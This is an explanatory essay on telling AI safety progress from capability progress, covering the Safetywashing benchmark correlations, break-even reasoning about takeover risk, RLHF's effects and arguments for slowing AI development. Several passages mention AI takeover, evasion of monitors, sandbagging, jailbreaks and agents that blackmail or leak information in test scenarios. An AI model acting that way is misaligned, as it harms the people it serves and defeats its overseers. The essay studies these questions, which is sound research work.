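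According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a later stage that uses more selected text, and from the reinforcement learning tasks. The model may therefore still have been trained on text about hacking in the first stage of pretraining, which could partly explain why the drop was small.

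The filtered model missed 19% of the test, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already dangerous. In a test by the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of AI hacking ability. Someone worried about an AI escaping its developer's control would want a much larger reduction in that ability.

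A larger reduction could harm the public more, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot's test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so the drop of 9.5 points could come from a loss of either skill. A hospital choosing a model to check its old software would need to know how well Kimi K3.1 Pro finds and repairs flaws, which the combined score doesn't show.

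## Telling progress in safety from progress in capability

Moonshot's hacking test combined two skills in one score, and many safety tests have a similar fault. Their scores depend on general ability as well as the quality they are named after, so a model may score higher just because it is larger. Its developer can then report progress in safety when it has only made the model more capable.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety research should improve safety without raising *general capabilities*, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision making. It calls any such rise caused as a side effect of safety work a *capabilities externality*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

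One reason to separate progress in safety from progress in capability is that intelligence can help or harm. A smarter system avoids more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it, or the person using it, has bad aims. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted doesn't make an agent honest or kind. When a project raises both a safety score and general capability, nobody can be sure that overall risk has fallen.

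### What counts as differential progress

*Differential progress* is an advance in safety that is larger than the advance in general capability that comes with it. Safety and capability are measured in different units, so Hendrycks and Mazeika compare them using the default trend. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point on a capability test goes with two extra points on a safety test. A method that adds three points of capability and six of safety only follows the trend, while one that adds three points of capability and ten of safety is differential progress. The cautious version of this standard requires a gain in safety with almost no gain in capability.

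Their worked example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

They apply the same thinking to truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models.

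To check a new method, a researcher would measure its effect on both a safety score and standard capability tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a checklist on which authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. This is easy to do without measuring anything. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, which is about values at four levels, from the individual to the whole world, Hou and Green (2023) answered that their framework prompts people to consider safety before capabilities. That answer may be fair for a paper that builds no model, but no measurement could have contradicted it.

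### Safety gains that need capability

Some safety gains require capability. A chatbot that knows no medicine will give bad medical advice however honest it is, and a coding agent that confuses two folders needs to get better at telling them apart. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that an agent with a better understanding of the world is less likely to cause unwanted side effects, and that planning further ahead may help an agent avoid irreversible actions. They would leave such gains to the many people who already work on capabilities.

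This division of labour suits takeover prevention better than social alignment. Harms from incompetence shrink when a system gets better at its task, so much of the work on reducing them doesn't count as safety research under the rule. The rule excludes this work because it was written to reduce existential risk, so someone whose main worry is wrongful arrests has little reason to adopt it.

The cautious version can also exclude the better of two projects. Suppose one project reduces expected harm by 1 unit and adds no capability, while another reduces it by 10 units but adds capability expected to cause 2 units of harm. The second reduces expected harm by 8 units on balance, but the rule still ranks the first higher. A ratio of safety to capability has the same defect, because a project with no capability gain has an infinite ratio however little it improves safety. The best defence of the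 cautious version is that people who build models have strong incentives to underestimate the harm from added capability, and a simple rule is harder to manipulate than an estimate.

Training a model to flag uncertain answers need not make it more capable, but it could still speed up AI development by bringing in revenue, much as Habryka feared with WebGPT. A hospital might buy such a model when it would not buy one that presents guesses as fact. The rule does not count this effect of revenue, probably rightly, because it would then exclude nearly all safety work that anyone wants to use.

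Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study problems that only very capable systems will have. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable models in time. Their reply looks stronger now than it did in 2022, because researchers can study sandbagging and evasion of monitors in commercial models.

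### Scoring 26 chat models

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurements of how closely popular safety tests track general capability. They tested 26 open-weight chat models, all now long out of date, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Ren later led the work on MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy.

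The method has three steps. First, they gave every model 12 capability tests, including MMLU and several tests of mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each test so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Next, they combined the 12 rescaled scores z into one:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

The weights w are the ones that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting combination is the *first principal component*. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so a model good at one of these tests was usually good at the others.

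Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The correlation is 100% if both rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are exactly opposite. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers the correlation from 100% to 90%. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

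| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups more equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Favours stereotypes less | 28.5% |
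| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Relies less on stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Knows less that could help build a weapon | −87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. Its high correlation is unsurprising because it measures reading comprehension.

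ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but they are at opposite ends of the table. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. They warn against relying on this distinction between capability and propensity without measuring, because verbal arguments had often misled people about which tests track capability. For example, more capable models did better on an older test of resistance to tricky questions (81.5%) but slightly worse at resisting three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (−28.4% to −42.8%).

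Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing*, modelled on "greenwashing", for passing off an advance in capability as an advance in safety. Companies may do it to improve their public image and researchers to win grants, but it doesn't have to be deliberate. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. About half the tests in the study were correlated with capability closely enough to make safetywashing easy.

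The three bias tests in the table had low correlations, so larger models did not automatically do better on them. Work that improves those scores is therefore a poor example of capability research presented as safety research. A person worried only about takeover might still mistakenly call it safetywashing when a company advertises less biased models. Their objection is that reducing bias does nothing to prevent a takeover, which is a disagreement about priorities.

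### The choice of metric

Two measures of calibration can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is separate from capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, and with root-mean-square calibration error, which compares each level of confidence with how often the model is right at that level. The correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores but only 20.1% for calibration error.

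The explanation is that the Brier score adds two things together. For the answer a model chooses, with confidence c and actual rate of success p, it is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second doesn't depend on confidence, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but it has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. A company that switched from the first model to the second could report the lower Brier score as better calibration, even though the calibration error had increased. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes.

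A bias test's correlation with capability can also depend on which version is used. In BBQ, a model reads a passage about two people and answers a question such as which of them is bad at mathematics. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. In the other version it does, so the question mostly tests reading. The correlation with capability is −37.3% for the first version and 76.8% for the second. The test's designers included the second version as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported it as a measure of safety.

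### What this means for the conflict

The argument that social alignment and takeover prevention conflict depends on some social benefits coming with added capability. Among these 26 models, factual truthfulness rose with capability, so takeover researchers would have a reason to object if a developer trained a larger model to improve TruthfulQA scores. But scores on the bias tests improved little or not at all with capability, so reducing bias need not mean building a more capable model. People who want fairer loan decisions and people who fear takeover could support the same way of reducing bias.

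Whether a more capable model is also less biased depends largely on the kind of bias. When facial recognition makes more mistakes on darker-skinned faces, correcting those mistakes improves both fairness and accuracy. The tests in the table mostly measure stereotyping and unequal treatment, which a very capable model can still show.

More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, but a model can become more truthful without becoming more capable, for example by being trained to admit ignorance. The version of TruthfulQA in the table would miss that improvement because it is multiple choice and gives no credit for abstaining. Changing the format may not be enough. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work on LessWrong, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) report that the version with free-form answers also tracked capability closely.

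### From many models to one change

A correlation across models depends on how companies happened to build them. In the comments under that summary, the reader shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training. Some of the correlation could therefore come from better safety training rather than from capability itself. The reader added that if developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues later trained show how this might happen. Anyone could also lower a correlation by selecting which models to include.

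One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. He proposed them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. If a safety technique works so well that every leading company adopts it, the most capable models will also be the safest, and the correlation will rise. A safety test could then appear to measure capability because safety research had succeeded.

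The 26 models are not 26 independent pieces of evidence either, since eight of them belong to one family, Qwen 1.5.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. Suppose three models, in order of capability, score 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 on a safety test. The correlation is 100%, but the gain is too small for anyone to advertise, and a method that raised the score to 80 would obviously have achieved something that greater capability had not. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested looking at how much a score rises with capability, and the co-author accepted that a test with little variation between models is usually less open to abuse.

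A safety test can have a low correlation with capability and still be useless, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a good score can reflect a reduction in harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count a minor failure and a disaster equally. Pass rates also ignore how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests about hate. After accounting for how often people make each kind of request, Yu and colleagues estimate that unrefused requests about hate would be roughly six times as common as unrefused requests about self-harm.

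A safety goal can still matter even if scores on its test correlate highly with general capability. The summary on LessWrong advises safety researchers to leave such goals to capability researchers, because larger models will meet them anyway. This may be good advice about where to spend a small safety budget, but it doesn't help a patient whose chatbot misleads her this year. The summary also grants that the test may be a bad measure of a goal that matters. If a test of honesty turns out to measure general knowledge, for example, researchers need a better test.

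### Newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It examines whether tests that share a label, such as "bias" or "reasoning", rank models alike, using 53 models and the 48 of 56 tests that gave usable rankings. Capability tests mostly ranked models alike, even across labels. Tests of bias, of refusal and of spotting unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs with the same label ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

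Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual questions, using a simple version of the ability formula from educational testing. For each pair of tests, they compared predictions based on one ability score per model with predictions based on a separate score for each test. Separate scores improved the AUROC by only 0.012 for an ethics test paired with a capability test, the same as for two capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 for a test of refusing harmful requests paired with a test of not refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

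This supports the main point of *Safetywashing* on newer models, and the broad pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. But it weakens the reassuring conclusion about bias. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report, tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. A model that answers an ambiguous question with a stereotype may be biased, or it may just reason badly. By contrast, on a test that asks models to guess people's incomes, models with more knowledge did worse, perhaps because they knew more about how income actually differs between groups. A developer could therefore improve the fairness score on that test by making the model less knowledgeable.

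The low correlations for bias in 2024 could therefore mean that bias really is separate from capability, or that the tests measure several different things, some of which rise with capability while others fall. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between tests as proof that the tests are bad, since bias can take many forms. Developers can probably reduce some kinds of bias without making a model more capable, but the tests are too inconsistent to establish this for bias in general.

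Tests of agent safety have the same problem with metrics. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four such tests. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and says whether each was unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gets 0.690 on the test's usual metric, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. R-Judge scores had a 71% correlation with MMLU scores when measured by balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, but a 16% correlation when measured by the share of safe records a model correctly calls safe.

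That second figure was 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. Two of the safety scores also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64% among seven models, but the correlation was only 2% among 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' figures are more reliable because they tested 26 models, but a difference such as that between 28.5% and 33.2% is still not meaningful.

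Newer work gives some support to the negative correlations of 2024. Among 21 of the models Wang and colleagues studied, those that knew more were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% between knowledge and avoiding such acts). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys 40 tests and notes that several found more misbehaviour or greater vulnerability to attack in more capable models. In several tests, agents also took actions they recognised as unsafe, which fits the gap between knowing what is right and doing it.

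### A yardstick for takeover

The best evidence about the conflict between the two agendas comes from testing the same model before and after a change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised. Tice and colleagues came close to this when they added examples of well-behaved AI to the training text. Misaligned choices became much rarer and general ability fell slightly, which is clear differential progress by the usual standard.

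But people who fear takeover care about particular abilities, such as evading a monitor or recognising a test, which a general capability score may not reveal. An intervention could leave MMLU scores unchanged and still make a model better at recognising tests, as happened with the ordinary fine-tuning that Nayan and colleagues studied. A developer who wants to show that a safety measure doesn't help a misaligned system should therefore test those abilities directly, as well as general capability.

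## How researchers weigh the two kinds of harm

Tests of particular abilities can show how much an intervention would help a misaligned system. The developer then has to decide whether the social benefit is worth the added danger.

Suppose an intervention averts social harm worth B and raises the chance of takeover by d, and a takeover would cause a loss of L. On average, the intervention is worth

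B − d × L,

so it breaks even when d = B/L.

As an illustration, suppose an update to a medical chatbot would save 1,000 lives, and a takeover would kill all 8 billion people. The ratio of benefit to loss, B/L, is then one in 8 million. If the update raises the chance of takeover by less than that, it does more good than harm. If a takeover would be only a tenth as bad as everyone's death, the break-even point rises to one in 800,000. If the loss includes future generations, the break-even point falls far below one in 8 million.

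No test can detect such a small change in the chance of takeover. For people who think takeover is a real possibility, the exact size of B therefore matters less than whether d is positive or negative. d could be negative if the update also made the model easier to supervise. Someone who has no idea whether d is positive or negative might treat it as zero on average and decide based on the social benefit. That seems reasonable when the update teaches a model about skin diseases, but not when it teaches the model to hack. If most future failures are erratic, as Hägele and colleagues suspect, d is probably small for most interventions.

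### What would happen anyway

The model compares a world with the intervention to a world without it. But companies want accurate chatbots, so one of them might soon make the same update without any help from safety researchers. If the chance of this is r, a researcher who makes the update changes the outcome only in the remaining cases, and her work is worth

(1 − r) × (B − d × L).

If someone else might have made an update anyway, the benefit and danger a researcher adds by making it shrink by the same factor, so her net effect gets smaller but doesn't switch between good and bad. Suppose an update saves 1,000 lives and raises the chance of takeover by one in 16 million, an expected loss of 500 lives. Its net benefit is 500 lives. If there is a 90% chance that a company would have made it anyway, the researcher's contribution is only 50 lives. She would do better to work on something that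 saves 200 lives and that nobody else would do.

The same discount applies to harmful work. If someone else would have done a harmful project anyway, doing it may have added little harm, but that doesn't make the project good.

In practice, a company might make the update later or differently, so the benefit and the danger may not shrink by the same amount. If the researcher makes the update six months before the company would, patients benefit for those six months. If no model is yet capable of takeover, the update adds no direct danger during that time, though it may attract investment that brings dangerous models sooner. Or suppose the researcher gives the chatbot a closed medical library, and the company would have given it an open browser. Her version could reduce the danger even if it helps patients no more than the company's would.

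### Christiano's defence of human feedback

Researchers had already argued over these questions about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train WebGPT on people's preferences. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against critics who thought it had done more harm than good.

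He mainly argued that researchers can hardly make progress on difficult alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. They learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. Many of the more ambitious proposals also need the same components, especially a way to learn what to reward from a small number of expensive human judgements.

He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days and put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

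He also doubted that making AI less useful is a good way to delay its development. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. If people hold back now, they may underestimate what AI can do and advance more abruptly later, with less time to study the most dangerous systems.

Habryka disagreed about the acceleration. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

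Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion increased it by 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building very advanced systems.

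They still disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface and improvements in the underlying model. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives were not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. One failed product can't settle whether the alternatives are viable, since nobody knows how well a careful team would have done without RLHF.

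Another commenter under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that one has to weigh negative effects against positive ones.

Both replies are correct, but an early start also makes the dangers arrive sooner. His defence works only if safety research gained more from the early start than capability research did, which would make it a case of differential progress. Christiano himself gave a reason to doubt that it did. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but these turned out to need models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could perhaps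 have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

### Four things that decide where to work

Kosoy's reply to Critch's ranking of research areas covers more than cooperation between AI systems. It describes three possible outcomes. In the worst, powerful AI follows nobody's wishes. In the second, it follows the wishes of a small group, which gains absolute power. In the best, it serves humanity as a whole. Which problem deserves more work, preventing the first outcome or preventing the second, then depends on:

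- the default pace, or how fast each problem will get solved without extra effort;
- how difficult each problem is in itself;
- how far progress on one depends on progress on the other;
- how bad rule by a few would be for everyone else.

A field's default pace is how fast it would advance without safety researchers, so the earlier argument about what would happen anyway also applies to whole fields. Companies lose customers when chatbots make things up, so they will work hard on accuracy whatever safety researchers do. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a model could evade a monitor.

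A less important problem can need solving first when a more important one depends on it. For example, a method for combining the wishes of millions of people has little use until someone can get one AI system to follow one person's wishes, even if combining them matters more in the end.

The fourth item adds a second kind of catastrophe to the model. Suppose a method for controlling AI lowers the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of rule by a few by 5 points. If rule by a few is a tenth as bad as takeover, the method prevents twice as much expected harm as it causes. If it is a fifth as bad, the two harms are equal, and if it is worse than that, the method causes more expected harm than it prevents.

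Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that the AI risk community should focus mainly on making AI serve society as a whole, and wanted more detailed arguments about these four items. Another commenter asked how technical research could prevent rule by a few, since a group that had already won power would have little reason to use a method for sharing it. Kosoy answered that politicians would have to require such methods by law, and that researchers could at least give them something workable to require.

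### Who uses the research

In 2024, Critch argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because whether it helps or harms depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient AI can help someone build a dangerous one, and a truthful AI also gives true answers to people with harmful plans. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers find faults, but also build the next model faster.

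He also argued that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because a company can sell a system sooner once it does what customers want. Unlike Habryka, he did not conclude that this makes alignment work bad. Faster development may sometimes be safer, for example if a long delay would let computing power pile up until a new system could suddenly use all of it.

On this view, d depends on who uses a technique as well as on the technique itself. A tool that detects deception might lower the chance of takeover if outside auditors use it. But if a developer trains a model against the same tool, the model may learn to deceive in ways the tool misses.

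One commenter objected that researchers can do useful work on obedience without forecasting who will use it. If the main danger is that nobody can specify a safe goal for a powerful AI, then making AI more obedient helps on average, even if some people misuse the result. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers must always predict how others will apply their work. But it assumes that misuse is the smaller danger, and researchers can't judge that without thinking about who will use the technique.

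### Better alignment and worse misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this assumption for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual ability. An AGI with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and it might disempower humanity. An AGI that reliably does what its operators want could let them dominate everyone else.

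Some researchers argue that the two dangers trade off in practice, though not by definition. An AGI that serves a particular group puts people outside that group at risk, but nobody would be left outside if it served everyone whose interests count morally. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough for someone to use it to carry out a long malicious plan.

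A system can also match its operators' current goals without following later changes to them. This would make it harder for the operators to misuse the system over a long period. But if their goals changed, the system would become misaligned, and the danger of takeover would return.

Next, they look at existing techniques. RLHF and Constitutional AI (the method Del Pinal and colleagues used) usually aim to make a model harmless as well as helpful. But the same techniques work for other aims, and the researchers who developed Constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. A developer, or anyone who steals a model's weights, can use such methods to replace the model's values with worse ones. Users have fewer options, but they can try jailbreaks.

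Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could get the system to follow a plan reliably. Del Pinal and colleagues' results with subordinate models support part of this. But one of their models helped with nearly all harmful requests before it had any safety training, so a model without that training may be quite useful to someone who only wants dangerous information. The tradeoff is more convincing for a long project that an AI agent must carry out without supervision.

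They propose several remedies:

- more research on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without giving anyone a new way to steer it;
- more research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned;
- "worst-case AI safety", a search for methods that prevent takeover but don't give people fine control over what an AI does;
- safety tests that cover misuse by developers and thieves as well as by users;
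- a short statement in every technical alignment paper on how others could misuse the method.

Limiting fine control over AI to prevent worst-case outcomes has a social downside, because the same control lets a hospital make a chatbot cautious with children. Robustness has a milder version of this problem, since a very robust model will be harder to correct if developers choose its goals badly.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect more from governance than from technical methods. They use the term "uniform improvements" for measures such as outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and less competition between developers, because each could reduce takeover risk, misuse risk or both, and there is little reason to expect either to rise. Releasing a model's weights is an exception because it gives more people the chance to misuse the model but prevents a few companies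 from having all the power.

### Concrete and speculative harms

Someone can use the break-even model to justify almost any conclusion, because L is so large and nobody can check the value they pick for d. But the people whom Michigan's computer wrongly accused of fraud can be identified, and court records document their cases. Researchers who care about such cases have good reason to object when an invented probability outweighs them.

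A harm can be speculative and still likely. An AI takeover can't be documented before it happens, so researchers who counted only documented harms would ignore the danger until it was too late. It is more defensible to ask people who cite takeover risk to explain how an intervention increases it and what evidence would change their minds. For example, researchers can test the claim that an update makes a model better at evading monitors.

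Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the other complaint, which is that quarrels about AI wiping out humanity have overshadowed careful analysis of the real risks. Its two writers, known for their work on environmental policy, doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own. But they take seriously the damage that governments and criminals could do with powerful AI, so they share some of the takeover researchers' concern about dangerous abilities.

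Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

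This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is much weaker evidence about competition for funding and legislators' time, which are limited. Researchers could study that competition by tracking grants and parliamentary hearings over time.

### The case for slowing down

Many people who fear takeover want AI to advance more slowly, but some of them also hope that capable AI will help make its successors safe. For them, preventing takeover doesn't depend only on keeping AI weak, so it doesn't clearly conflict with social alignment, even if social alignment needs competent AI.

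Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends both positions in a 2026 essay on capability restraint. He mainly argues that safety research takes time, and that if developers build dangerous systems before researchers know how to make them safe, humanity may lose control, however good the research would eventually have become.

Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could cure diseases and prevent wars, because people will die while they wait for it. Carlsmith uses a background death rate of 0.75% a year and guesses that other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% yearly risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold somewhere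 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

For example, suppose the chance of takeover is 20%, and a year of research would lower it to 17%. That 3-point drop is four times the yearly death rate, so the delay is worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive. If a later year would lower the risk by 0.5 points, those people should stop waiting. People who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival should wait longer, because for them a year's delay is only as bad as a 0.1-point rise in takeover risk.

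The decision depends more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of restraint who demand something close to proof of safety before development resumes. He guesses that a wise and well-coordinated world would slow down for several years. He cites Nick Bostrom, who reached a less patient conclusion in 2026 by considering only people now alive. Bostrom thought a delay of a few years at most would usually be worthwhile for them.

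Actual countries are not well coordinated. Carlsmith argues that their situation may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, whereas in a stag hunt, each side prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. In his example of a stag hunt, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

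To see when this works, suppose the outcomes have these illustrative values: 0 for extinction, 40 for a world led by the rival, 70 for a shared world, and 100 for a world led by your country. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win.

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) / 2 = 33 |

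You should go slowly if the rival does, since going slowly together is worth 63 and rushing alone is worth 50, but you should rush if the rival rushes. If you think a world led by the rival would be no better than extinction, and a shared world would be worth only 50, then going slowly together is worth 45 while rushing alone is still worth 50. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. How much each side fears rule by the other, the last item on Kosoy's list, can therefore determine whether restraint is stable.

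Carlsmith also describes how restraint could backfire. Enforcing a worldwide limit might concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and a limit that only democracies obeyed could let authoritarian states take the lead. Either result could make it more likely that a small group ends up in power, so a measure against AI takeover may carry social risks. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a government already exists to enforce it.

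### Using AI to make AI safe

Carlsmith thinks the time gained should go mainly to alignment research on actual AI systems, with AI doing much of the research. He considers human researchers too few and too slow. He disagrees with people who want the safety community to give up technical research and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

A model has to be capable to do useful safety research, so keeping models weak would mean giving up that help. But the same capabilities could help a model undermine the research. Carlsmith proposes restraining development in stages. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each increase in capability, and could use the models they already have to prepare for the next one.

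People who want to race ahead also argue that racing helps safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents their argument fairly. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need advanced systems to study, and those systems can also do research themselves. If alignment research advances only as fast as AI does, slowing AI down does little for safety.

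Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They list five catastrophic risks, among them takeover, misuse and a war that one country starts to keep another from getting AGI first. A country that puts speed first has less time to deal with any of them, and racing would also make technical safety research less effective. The winner may gain less than racers expect, since the first country to build AGI might still be unable to dominate the rest. Racing could make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but no country can be certain of this, and each can influence the other's choice through agreements or deterrence.

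Even if safety research needs capable AI, it doesn't necessarily need it soon. A company can use its current best model for alignment research for a year before training a better one. How much this would help depends on what current models can do.

By August 2026, AI agents could do quite a lot of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

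Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking which was better in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The decline may not be real. With 92 pairs, coin tosses would match at least 60% of the labels about one time in 25, so even the best score in August was only weak evidence of judgement. But there is no sign that more capable models had better judgement by November.

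For now, AI helps most with failures that researchers can already measure, such as sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy benefits the public directly. Scheming is harder because a model that schemes well leaves little to measure, and someone has to judge which indirect approaches are promising. Automated research may therefore help social alignment sooner than takeover prevention, although some failures it reduces, such as deception, matter to both.

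### When weakness is the main safeguard

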